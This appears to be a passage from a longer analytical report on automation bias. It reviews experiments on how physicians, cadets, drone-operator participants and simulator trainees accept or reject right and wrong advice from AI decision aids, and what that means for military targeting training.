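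Physicians who change their answers after seeing advice often improve them. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 US physicians watched a video of an actor portraying a patient with chest symptoms, answered four multiple-choice questions, consulted GPT-4 and could then revise their answers. The average score rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw a white male patient and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female patient. Their initial answers left plenty of room for improvement, since only 12% had chosen to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department.

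Goh's team did not plant any errors, so their trial provides little evidence about *b*. It also used a single case. The trial randomised which patient each physician saw, but every physician saw GPT-4's advice. No group reconsidered its answers without that advice, so some of the gain may have come from a second look at the question.

### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found the opposite problem among 223 dermatologists. Each dermatologist rated 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant", then saw an AI's rating on the same scale and could change their own. They knew the AI was right about 80% of the time, and it was wrong on 5 of the 24 images.

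Dermatologists kept their right answer in 85.6% of cases where the AI was wrong, so *b* was about 0.14. But they switched in only 10% of cases where they were wrong and the AI was right. Their accuracy rose by about one point, to 65%. They would have scored 79% if they had always copied the AI.

This looks like algorithm aversion, though the dermatologists may not have realised that they were less accurate than the AI, because they learned which answers were right only at the end. The scoring also hid some of the AI's influence, because a dermatologist who moved towards the right answer but stopped near the middle of the slider was still marked wrong. That cannot explain most of the result, since on average the dermatologists moved only about a tenth of the way towards the AI's position.

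A year later, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found much greater reliance among 46 physicians in dermatology. They answered multiple-choice questions in writing, then saw a language model's answer with links to its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They switched to the model's answer in 64% of the cases where they were wrong and it was right, and in 35% of the cases where they were right and it was wrong.

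In a pilot by Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, 59 nurses and 9 physicians accepted or rejected 21 recommendations, of which 11 were wrong. They accepted half of the wrong recommendations, even though they found out after each case whether they had chosen correctly. On average, they reported less trust in the wrong recommendations than in the correct ones.

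The published counts from four of these experiments are enough to compare how people did when they reviewed the advice with how they would have done by accepting all of it.

| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong | Went along with wrong advice | Turned down right advice | Correct after review | Correct if they had accepted everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | 13% | 35% | 36% | 83% | 88% |
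| Küper and colleagues | 21% | 14% | 90% | 65% | 79% |
| Festor and colleagues | 33% | 17% | 29% | 75% | 67% |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 52% | 50% | 16% | 66% | 48% |

The third and fourth columns are only roughly comparable across experiments. For the two dermatology experiments, they cover only cases where the advice could have changed a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, while for the other two they cover all cases. In the last two columns, which are easier to interpret, reviewing the advice led to more correct answers than accepting all of it only where a third or more of the advice was wrong. With the two more accurate aids, doctors who reviewed the advice got fewer answers right than they would have by accepting all of it, as did the radar operator with some skill.

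The table doesn't show that doctors should accept every recommendation, because it treats a missed cancer and a needless biopsy as equally serious mistakes, which a doctor would not do. In intensive care, blocking a safe recommendation may do little harm, because the physician can give a reasonable dose without it, but letting an unsafe dose through could kill the patient.

### Why the results differ so much

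In both dermatology experiments, specialists gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, so neither their specialism nor the order of events can explain why one group took up correct advice six times as often as the other. The task and the form of the advice are more likely explanations. Dermatologists looking at a lesion can rely on a trained eye, and a number on a slider gives them no reason to doubt their own judgment. A written question about treatment tests knowledge, and a cited source can supply knowledge they lack. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the second aid was also more accurate and the groups came from different countries.

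Sánchez proposes that aids help most when users can check them easily. A box drawn around part of a mammogram takes a moment to inspect, while a diagnosis in fluent prose takes nearly as much reasoning to check as to reach independently. This would explain why GPT-4 barely helped physicians in an earlier trial, Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on complex cases and physicians without it scored 74%, though GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Nobody has tested the explanation directly, but Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, also conclude from earlier research that people defer more as checking gets harder.

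Making an AI's advice easy to check protects mainly against commission errors, in which doctors follow wrong advice. When the AI flagged nothing, the breast-screening readers had no marked area to inspect, and they missed cancers they would probably have found without the AI.

Expertise helps people reject wrong advice, but it can also make them less willing to accept correct advice. The more experienced dermatologists in Küper's study relied less on the AI and gained no more from it than their juniors did. A 2024 meta-analysis of 12 studies, *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, found the smallest gains among dermatologists and the largest among doctors from other fields. In the intensive care experiment, junior physicians compensated for inexperience by asking for help in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior physicians.

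Time pressure deserves more study than it has had. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment using pathologists' tasks, found automation bias in its purest form in about 7% of cases. A time limit did not make it more frequent, but people who were short of time seemed to follow the AI's wrong output more closely. There were so few biased cases that the experiment could have missed an effect on frequency.

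The share of wrong advice also matters, because researchers plant far more errors in their studies than good clinical systems make. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial of a real system for reading lung tissue, the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 aided readings (2.3%). The pathologist adopted the AI's error in a way that met the trial's strict definition of harm in 12 readings, which is one in ten of the AI's errors and about one in 440 of all aided readings.

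Other deployed systems have done more harm. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, cites a study of electrocardiogram (ECG) machines that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drug treatment.

A decision aid can still be worth having even if it misleads its users when it is wrong. Sánchez reviews a Swedish screening trial of almost 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard two readers, and the reading workload was 44% lower.

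### Do explanations or a first answer reduce errors?

Designers often add explanations so that users can catch mistakes. In the intensive care experiment, the screen offered four kinds, including the patient data that had most influenced the recommendation. Eye-tracking data from 19 of the physicians showed that they looked more at the AI's screen when its advice was unsafe, but they did not look more at the explanations, the chart or the monitor. They seem to have recognised an unsafe dose by comparing it with the one they already had in mind.

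In a separate experiment summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased recommendations. The clinicians' accuracy fell, and visual explanations did not eliminate the decline.

Cited sources have a stronger effect, both when the model is right and when it is wrong. Chanda and colleagues asked each physician whether the sources supported the model's answer. Physicians who had been wrong switched to the model's right answer in 77% of cases when they saw support and 34% when they saw none. But when the model was wrong, physicians who had been right kept their answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they saw support, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw none.

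Physicians had good reason to pay attention to the sources. The model was right 93% of the time when a majority of raters judged that the sources supported its answer, and 66% of the time otherwise. The danger lay in the minority of wrong answers that came with a convincing citation. Support was not assigned at random, so some of its apparent influence may have come from physicians who were already persuaded by the answer and therefore judged its sources generously.

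A warning about the individual case may work better than an explanation. In the randomised trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which was deliberately wrong. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus a score and traffic light for each recommendation based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

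The traffic light adds a second opinion, whereas an explanation comes from the same system that made the mistake. It would help less if all the models made the same mistakes. The trial tested the two cues together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

The evidence for having physicians decide before they see the advice is weaker than the practice's popularity suggests. Physicians answered first in the intensive care experiment, both dermatology experiments and Goh's chest-pain trial. In the two dermatology experiments, they still gave way to wrong advice in 14% to 35% of the relevant cases. None of the four studies had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so it is unclear from them whether the order helped. Sánchez lists forming a diagnosis before consulting the AI as a proposal whose effect on diagnosis nobody has evaluated.

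One trial did use both orders. According to *AI Consilium*, Everett and colleagues (2026) found that physicians did better than with conventional resources whether the AI gave its opinion first or second. This does not show which order protects better against wrong advice. Answering first may also have a drawback, because doctors might defend the answer they have committed to, as Küper's dermatologists perhaps did. A more certain benefit is that if doctors write down their answers before seeing the advice, a hospital can later work out its own *a* and *b*.

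Dratsch has also suggested making users feel accountable for their own decisions, according to the Radiological Society of North America, but the mammography experiment did not test this. Reminding people of their responsibility did not help in the hiring research mentioned earlier, and a doctor who could be sued for following bad advice or for ignoring good advice may not know whether to accept a recommendation.

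### Triage aids and DARPA's In the Moment

These problems also matter in military triage, which means deciding which casualties to treat or evacuate first. In 2022 the US Army set out a plan for AI assistants that would help make these decisions when supplies or specialists are short, according to *Opportunities for Artificial Intelligence in Operational Medicine*. Most existing work is more modest. *TC3-VLM*, a paper on AI for combat casualty care, lists aids that detect shock from vital signs or predict the risk of severe bleeding. It also cites evidence that general-purpose models rate too many emergency patients as urgent and miss some of the most serious cases, and both errors are dangerous when a medic has only one helicopter.

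Britain's ATRACT project is developing a drone that finds wounded soldiers with visual and thermal cameras and helps medics set priorities. *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system* describes its purpose as speeding up triage in the first minutes after an injury. The version in Ahmad, Pina and colleagues' *ATRACT* (2026) sorts injuries into low, mild and severe and leaves the final decision to a person. The drone's ratings will be hard for that person to check. A radiologist can look at an image again, but a medic who doubts the drone may have to cross dangerous ground, which the drone is meant to prevent. If it rates a dying soldier's injuries as low, the medic may have no reason to go and look.

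Experts often disagree about triage. One medic may treat the worst injured first, while another may start with those most likely to survive. The launch statement for In the Moment, a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), described its aim as measuring how closely an algorithm matches trusted human decision-makers where there is no agreed right answer (DARPA, 2022).

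Researchers identify attributes that distinguish one decision-maker from another, and developers build algorithms that can match them. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes a score for how closely an algorithm aligns with a person, and a planned test of whether closer alignment makes people more willing to delegate. The contractor CACI was responsible for the evaluation. DARPA gave a university laboratory and a research institute the job of fitting the results into policy and practice (DARPA, 2023).

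McVay, of CACI, reports in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* that alignment predicts trust, and that alignment on several attributes predicts delegation. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* states that the company's aligned algorithms earned higher trust ratings than baseline models, though Kitware was describing its own product.

People can be willing to delegate to an aid without relying on it in the right cases. Without an agreed right answer, nobody can tell whether they delegated in the right cases, so *a* and *b* cannot be calculated. Close alignment could even make an aid less useful as a check, because the person and the aid would tend to make the same mistakes. For example, a medic may gladly delegate to an algorithm that weighs casualties as the medic does, and both may then overlook the same casualty.

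HSToday reported that the programme originally planned to move from small military units to mass-casualty events. Its second phase, which began in April 2025, instead extended the work to cybersecurity. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the trade-offs there between keeping data secret, intact and available. Kitware says the broader goal of that phase is delegation with the human "off the loop", in which case the system would no longer be a decision aid.

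### From the clinic to the target list

Targeting staffs probably share the weaknesses seen in these experiments. Wrong advice misled people with years of training, a missing flag changed where they looked, and a plausible source made a wrong answer more persuasive. An analyst who sees a satellite image attached to a nomination is in a similar position to a physician who sees a citation. Targeting staffs may also share the doctors' reluctance to accept good advice, especially senior officers who trust their own judgment. The effects are much less likely to be the same size.

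Mistakes can be harder for military staffs to discover than for doctors. A hospital can check a diagnosis against a biopsy or the patient's later health. After a strike, the evidence of what a building contained may lie under rubble, and if the staff reject a target nomination, they may never learn whether it was sound. Staff who cannot see their mistakes have little chance to adjust how much they trust the aid. Good feedback would not solve the problem alone, though, since the nurses and physicians in Choudhury's study had it after every case and the problem remained.

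Doctors and military staff also have different amounts of time, and doctors do not always have more. Physicians in Qazi's study had an average of 12 and a half minutes per case, and those in Festor's had about seven. Captain Rogers had less than four minutes, but a staff choosing fixed targets may have days. The intensive care result is therefore more relevant to planned strikes than to air defence, provided that reviewers get several minutes for each target and form their own view of it before they see the software's recommendation.

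Unlike a disease, an opponent can deliberately deceive a decision aid by learning what it detects, building decoys that resemble those targets, and moving weapons to places where it tends to miss them. The aid's accuracy last month may then be a poor guide to its accuracy today, and its errors may cluster where the opponent wants them. A good decoy can also fool the analyst who checks the image, so the analyst's errors and the aid's are less independent than they would be in a clinic.

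Without a reliable error rate for an aid, a commander cannot tell whether reviewing its recommendations improves decisions or makes them worse. In the table of experiments, the same review habits that help when an aid is wrong half the time do harm when it is wrong an eighth of the time. Even a known error rate can go out of date. Goh and colleagues found that by May 2024 ChatGPT sometimes gave different advice on their chest-pain case, suggesting a stress test within days instead of a visit to the emergency department.

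Hospitals have also failed to notice high error rates. Hundreds in the United States adopted a sepsis warning system before anyone had evaluated it independently. In a study that Sánchez reviews, researchers checked the system against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had not noticed this in daily use because they saw the alerts one patient at a time. To find a similar fault in a targeting aid, a force would need to verify the outcomes of a large set of recommendations and also check places that the software never flagged.

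## Whether training helps: West Point cadets and operators shown the aid's failures

Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners did, so people can probably learn to doubt a decision aid. But an army cannot give a lieutenant years of practice before a deployment, and the trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped. Two other lines of research address the question more directly. One compares future US Army officers with civilians of a similar age, but does not vary their training. The other does vary training, though with engineering students rather than soldiers, by letting some of them see an aid fail and only warning the rest.

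### The West Point experiment

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues emailed 529 cadets taking a compulsory international relations course at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 236 completed the experiment for a small amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with the 702 respondents to a 2022 survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. That survey, described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), had given the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries.

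Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy by comparing its wing taper, wing tips and tail with a guide. The first five rounds were practice, with no time limit and immediate feedback. In the ten real rounds that followed, part of the aircraft was obscured and participants had seven or ten seconds for each round.

After giving a first answer, participants usually received advice and could then change their answer. The advice came from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The researchers described this source as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing, and they made the advice right or wrong at random. These variations produced eight conditions. In a ninth, participants learned that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

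Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias by counting the times people switched to the AI's wrong answer. They used only the five easier rounds because a hidden feature in the harder ones could make it impossible to check the advice by eye.

| | Cadets | Young civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of easy trials | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
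| The same, where the advice was wrong, after adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Algorithm aversion", as published | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

The adjusted rates come from a regression that controls for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI. Their 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians. The evidence is weaker than it might seem from the number of trials, because each person completed several and the cadets made only 20 of these errors in total. The difference is significant at the 5% level when the analysis accounts for repeated answers by the same person, compared with the 0.1% level in the simpler test, which treats every trial as independent.

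Cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the source as well tested (8.5% of the time) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). Whether the source was an AI or a human made almost no difference to the cadets (6.5% and 6.1%). Neither distinction had a significant effect on the young civilians.

Kahn and colleagues read this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the "well-tested" source was right no more often than the other, because the researchers randomised the quality of the advice separately. The cadets were responding sensibly to a claim about testing. An officer might respond the same way to a claim in a supplier's brochure, and would benefit only if it were true.

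### What the published rates count

The second and third rows of the table differ mainly because they use different denominators. Each cadet saw five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 easy trials with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues count 516. For the civilians, the expected number is 1,560 and the count is 1,592. Because the counts are close to the expected totals, the 3.9% and 9.0% seem to be shares of all these trials, including the half in which the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. Excluding that half doubles the rates to about 8% and 18%, close to the adjusted figures.

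The same problem makes the figures for algorithm aversion even less reliable. Kahn and colleagues define aversion as rejecting correct advice. Because the two groups had almost the same rate, they conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them more willing to accept good advice. But if the AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' trials, 229 rejections would mean the cadets turned down nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations.

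That is implausible for people who got 77% of the practice rounds right. Most of the correct recommendations must have matched the answers they had already given. A cadet who answers "enemy", sees the AI give the same answer and changes nothing has not rejected any advice, but the count appears to include such cases.

A rough correction assumes that first answers in these rounds were as accurate as those during practice, and that nobody abandoned a right answer after the AI had confirmed it. Under those assumptions, cadets refused correct advice in about half of the cases where it could have helped them, and civilians did so in about 80%. By these estimates, cadets were better than civilians at both taking good advice and refusing bad advice.

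The correction is unreliable, though. The same assumptions imply that civilians adopted wrong advice more readily than right advice (35% against 20%), which is hard to believe. The published switching rates are also hard to reconcile. They are 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians in the summary statistics, but 6.5% and 11.6% in the comparison of conditions. The near-identical aversion rates are therefore weak evidence that cadets and civilians are equally reluctant to take good advice.

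### Did West Point make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training in warfighting and AI makes appropriate use more likely, but accept that they cannot prove it. All the cadets had been through the academy's programme, so the experiment cannot separate the programme's effect from that of being the kind of person who applies to West Point and gets in.

The most serious rival explanation is skill at the task. The civilians scored 52% in practice, about what they would have scored by guessing between the two possible answers. Many of them had evidently not learned to use the guide, or were not trying. A person who is guessing loses nothing by switching to the AI's answer. Switching is also not clearly bias in Jovchevski and colleagues' sense if the person could not read the contrary evidence on the screen. The regression adjusts for practice scores, but a score out of five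 is a crude measure, so the adjustment probably does not remove all the influence of skill.

The full nine-country survey supports this explanation. Respondents who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. The perfect scorers also switched more often when the AI was described as well tested (about 20%) than when it was described as still in testing (16%), while the description made little difference to poor scorers. Kahn and colleagues connect this attention to testing with a West Point education, but civilians who were good at identifying the aircraft showed it too.

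The role of AI education is doubtful for another reason. Cadets scored far higher than civilians on an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience (0.41 against 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1), but in the regression this index did not predict who would follow wrong advice. If lessons about AI had protected the cadets, people who knew more about AI should have made fewer errors.

Cadets were also more sceptical of AI than civilians. Civilians who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed led by 7 points. General scepticism would make people slower to switch, whether the advice was good or bad.

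The two samples were also collected three years apart, and ChatGPT became widely used in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that the aircraft task requires no knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. They concede that newer tools explain some of the cadets' higher scores on AI background. The civilians also came from nine countries, so national differences could explain part of the gap.

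The experiment is still useful evidence against the idea that soldiers will accept whatever a machine recommends. A group of future officers, given a task they could do and advice they could check, followed wrong advice in only about one case in twelve. But the experiment does not identify which part of a cadet's education a force should copy. It also provides no evidence about omission errors, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers.

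### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn designed the nine-country survey to test whether people who know a little about AI rely on it most. They scored each respondent on quiz questions about AI, exposure to the subject, and experience with programming and AI products. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest scores, peaked at 25% for people with scores in between, and fell to 16% for people with the highest.

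They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If the comparison holds, a short introductory course could do harm by taking complete beginners from caution to overconfidence.

The curve supports that worry less than it appears to. Switching does not necessarily show automation bias, because the advice was right as often as it was wrong. The fall from 25% to 16% could mean that more knowledgeable people judged the advice better, or that they were more stubborn. Very few people were near the top of the scale, and only 25 of about 9,000 respondents answered both quiz questions fully correctly. The survey also compares different people at one time, so it cannot show how taking a course changes a person.

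A second result from Horowitz and Kahn is more relevant. Among respondents who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% for those with little AI background to nearly 70% for those with the most. This suggests better judgment, at least among people who were poor at the task. The difference may still reflect education or general ability, since people who can program probably differ from others in many ways.

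### Officers' opinions and a persuasive robot

Surveys suggest that American soldiers are wary of handing decisions to AI. According to Kahn and colleagues, military respondents trust AI in theory but are conservative about how forces should use and oversee it. They cite work by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow on US cadets' attitudes to future war, and a later experiment by Lushenko in the US military.

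Such opinions may not predict behaviour. Clinicians in Choudhury's pilot often accepted wrong recommendations despite trusting them less. Someone who believes in strict oversight can still fail to check a recommendation that looks plausible.

In another experiment, people reversed simulated decisions to kill when a robot disagreed with them, although the robot was choosing its answers at random. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had 135 people play the part of a drone operator. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had. A humanoid robot, either physically present or projected on a screen, then agreed or disagreed, and the participant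 could change the identification before deciding whether to fire a missile.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time and their decision about firing 62%. Their first answers had been right in 72% of trials, but accuracy fell to 54% after the robot disagreed. A physical robot was no more persuasive than a projected one. In a second experiment, participants trusted the most humanlike of several virtual robots only modestly more than the least humanlike.

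These figures allow an estimate of *a* and *b*, the rates at which people who disagree with an aid adopt its right and its wrong answers. Because the robot disagreed at random, 28% of its objections were correct. Given that share, the reversal rate and the final accuracy imply that *a* was about 0.72 and *b* about 0.53. Participants were therefore more likely to adopt the robot's answer when it was right. But when it was wrong, they still gave up their own right answer more often than not, and wrong objections were far more common than right ones.

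The robot had told participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. Those who reversed their answers had initially been less confident in them, averaging 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. Deferring to a partner when unsure is often reasonable, but here it was a mistake because the robot's advice was uninformative. Participants could not discover this because nobody told them after each trial whether they had been right.

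These results probably differ so much from West Point's because the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide during the easy rounds, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a memory of an image that had flashed past. Staff reviewing a building are closer to the cadets' situation because they can reopen the satellite picture, while a crew following a brief radar contact may be closer to that of Holbrook's participants. Holbrook and colleagues say that they did not intend to model real targeting procedures, so their percentages are a poor estimate of how often a drone crew would err. But their experiment does suggest that a spoken warning gives little protection when people cannot check the advice.

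### Letting operators meet the failures

Operators may learn more from watching an aid fail than from being told that it can. Psychologists in Berlin tested this with a simulator of a spacecraft's life-support system. The operator monitors oxygen, pressure and temperature while doing two side tasks. An aid raises an alarm when something breaks, diagnoses the fault and proposes a repair. The operator can check the diagnosis by opening tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which disappears after ten seconds.

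In an early experiment, reported by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), some trainees saw a diagnostic aid give wrong diagnoses during practice, while others were only told that it might fail. The first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly but did not look any harder for faults when the aid reported none.

Bahner and colleagues therefore tested the opposite kind of failure with 23 engineering students. They warned every student that the aid could fail and said to cross-check it. During an hour of practice, the aid missed two of ten faults for one group and caught all ten for the other.

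The main session lasted 100 minutes. After nine correct alarms, the aid missed a fault. Of the students who had received only the warning, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail. When the aid missed another fault later in the session, the rates were 22% and 18%. The gap presumably narrowed because the first group had by then seen the aid fail too. With about a dozen people in each group, the percentages are imprecise, but the first difference is too large to attribute to chance.

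Then the aid made a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students acted on it, with no difference between the groups. Seeing the aid miss faults had taught them to watch only for missed faults. Likewise, an analyst who has practised rejecting warehouses that the software misidentified may be no better at noticing one it never flagged. A course would have to include both misidentified and missed targets.

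In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had 88 engineering students use an aid that sometimes gave wrong diagnoses. All the students had first passed a test of finding faults without the aid. For half of them, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave everyone either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one.

Of the students who had not seen the aid fail before, 20.4% (nine people) followed the last diagnosis, compared with 4.5% (two people) of those who had. These small numbers leave the size of the effect uncertain, but the students were randomly assigned to groups, which cannot be said of the cadets. The length of the run of correct diagnoses made no clear difference. The longer run took about two hours, so one early failure can influence people for at least that long. The experiment did not test whether the effect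 would last through weeks of routine work.

The students' trust in the aid fell sharply after they saw it fail early on. Over the next two hours the aid performed well, but their trust never reached the level of the group that had not seen a failure. They did not take significantly longer to check each diagnosis, which is reassuring for a busy staff. But Reichenbach's team measured how often people followed wrong advice, so the comparison does not show how many correct diagnoses they rejected.

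That matters because rejecting good advice can easily lose more correct answers than the training adds. In the radar example, lowering *b* from 0.204 to 0.045, as the early failure did here, would add about 13 correct answers out of 1,000, but a fall of seven percentage points in *a* would cancel that gain. A force might accept a larger fall in *a* to avoid wrong strikes, but it would need to measure *a* to know how large the fall was.

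Specific information about an aid's errors might limit this drawback. In the mine-detection experiment *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people who knew the aid's false-alarm rate trusted it more than people who did not. Their readiness to report a mine also changed less when that rate changed. People can use a false-alarm rate to judge roughly how much to discount an alarm, which they can't do with a general warning that software makes mistakes.

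Information about an aid's failures has to stay current. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025), people received immediate feedback on their performance while an aid's reliability changed. Their trust depended on the aid's initial reliability and did not follow the later changes, although their scores did. Soldiers who learn on one version of a targeting aid may keep the same expectations after the aid is updated or an enemy learns to deceive it.

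### Looking without seeing

Training people to check more is not enough if they check without thinking. Of the 11 students in Reichenbach's experiment who followed the last wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to detect the mistake. Four of those five seemed to have looked at the readings without taking them in.

An earlier experiment on the same simulator gave a similar result. According to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), 18 participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened all the necessary data. They spent no longer on each reading than when the aid was right. Participants who caught the mistake slowed down as soon as the data contradicted the diagnosis.

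This complicates the distinction between people who never look at contrary evidence and people who see it and defer to the aid anyway, because most of these operators had looked, but apparently out of habit. For the same reason, a log showing that an analyst opened every image in a target folder does not prove that the analyst considered them. The time spent on each image might be more informative, particularly if it never varies between good and bad nominations.

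*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review that Manzey co-wrote, found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent it. The experiments with failing aids fit that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate". All of Reichenbach's students had been warned and told to cross-check, but a fifth of those who had not experienced a failure still followed the wrong diagnosis. Experiencing one failure cut that rate by three quarters, but not to zero.

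### Losing the skill to disagree

People who rely on an aid may lose the ability to do the task without it, and then the ability to tell when it is wrong. In the nine-country survey, people who performed well without the aid switched less, and this skill may explain much of the cadets' advantage. If regular use of an aid erodes the skill, the benefit of a course at the start of an officer's career will not last long.

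In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, participants managed faults by hand, then with one of three aids, and finally by hand again. One aid only diagnosed the fault, another also proposed a repair plan, and the third carried out the plan after the operator confirmed the diagnosis.

People who had used either of the first two aids got better at controlling the system by hand, as did a group that had no aid. People who had used the third did not improve as much, but their ability to diagnose faults did not suffer. The loss was therefore limited to the work that the aid had taken over completely, and was more a matter of missed practice than of forgetting.

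This is mildly encouraging for decision aids, which leave the decision to a person. The risk grows when software also does the work that follows approval, such as turning a target nomination into a strike plan. The same report cites an older experiment by Endsley and Kiris, in which people doing a planning task took longer to decide by themselves after a period with automated support. Planning a strike is more like that task than like repairing an oxygen valve. Both experiments were short, and neither shows what happens to a staff that uses an aid every day for years.

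Ringquist and Thompson (2026), two instructors at the US Army's staff college, fear that relying on software could erode commanders' moral judgment in a way that such tests would not detect. In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, they apply Aristotle's idea that people acquire practical wisdom by making decisions, as they acquire courage by acting bravely. They argue that a commander who repeatedly defers to software forms a habit of deferring, even if every recommendation is sound. They call this "moral deskilling" and want military education to include training against overreliance.

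Ringquist and Thompson offer an argument but no measurements, and the argument would be hard to test because no simulator can score practical wisdom. They do identify a problem that an accuracy score would miss. An officer who has approved a thousand correct nominations without thinking about them has had little practice for the one that raises a real moral question. But they do not show that officers made better moral judgments before they had software, and they accept that AI can reduce bias and that routinely ignoring a useful tool would be imprudent.

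### What armed forces teach

As of October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, that urges states to train the people who use these systems or approve their use. The training is meant to help them understand the systems' limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration leaves the method to each state.

According to Ringquist and Thompson, a US Army guide to data literacy for commanders and staffs lists automation bias among seven biases they should know about. At West Point, all cadets learn the basics of working with AI and computing tools, whatever their subject, and the academy's 2024–25 academic theme was humans and machines on the battlefield. The academy's description of the training, as Kahn and colleagues quote it, covers concepts, skills and responsible use. It gives no number of hours and mentions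 no exercise in which the aid is wrong.

The gap appears to be wider in India. Shaw, in *Automation Bias in Military Decision-Making*, an issue brief for the Indian defence think tank CENJOWS, writes that military training teaches people to operate equipment and read its displays. Two Indian military colleges are introducing modules on AI, but Shaw says these often explain what the technology is and neglect how it fails. Shaw found "little evidence" of exercises in which instructors program the AI to mislead trainees. This is one analyst's assessment, and classified or local exercises may exist. Shaw's criticism resembles that of Patriot training before 2003, which relied on rote drills.

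Shaw also points out that Indian soldiers may have to use decision aids at high altitude, where cold and lack of oxygen impair attention. A soldier who passes a test in a warm classroom may still lack the concentration to question a recommendation at 14,000 feet. None of the experiments on failing aids involved this kind of strain.

Michael Hay, a research psychologist at a US Army leadership centre, writes in an article for the Modern War Institute that nobody yet knows the full extent of automation bias in Army units under the stress of combat. He wants the Army to run experiments at its combat training centres, where units fight realistic mock battles. The experiments would vary fatigue and tempo, and compare how confidence scores, ranked lists and colour codes affect soldiers' decisions. He compares the problem to navigation, in which units already practise with map and compass in case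 they lose GPS.

Hay also proposes testing teams, which the West Point and Berlin experiments did not do. In NASA flight-deck experiments he cites, crews with automated checklists talked to each other less before acting than crews with paper ones. On a targeting staff, the analyst, the lawyer and the commander can correct one another only if they talk. Training each of them separately to doubt the software might achieve little if having it makes them less likely to voice their doubts.

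Trainees don't need many hours to get their first experience of a failing aid. Bahner's students had one hour of practice that included two missed faults, and Reichenbach's saw a single wrong diagnosis. An academy could randomly assign some classes to such a session and others to a lecture, then give everyone the aircraft task a month later. It would need to record first answers and count separately how often each group accepted right and wrong advice. Instructors would also have to repeat the session whenever the software changed, and include missed targets as well as false ones.

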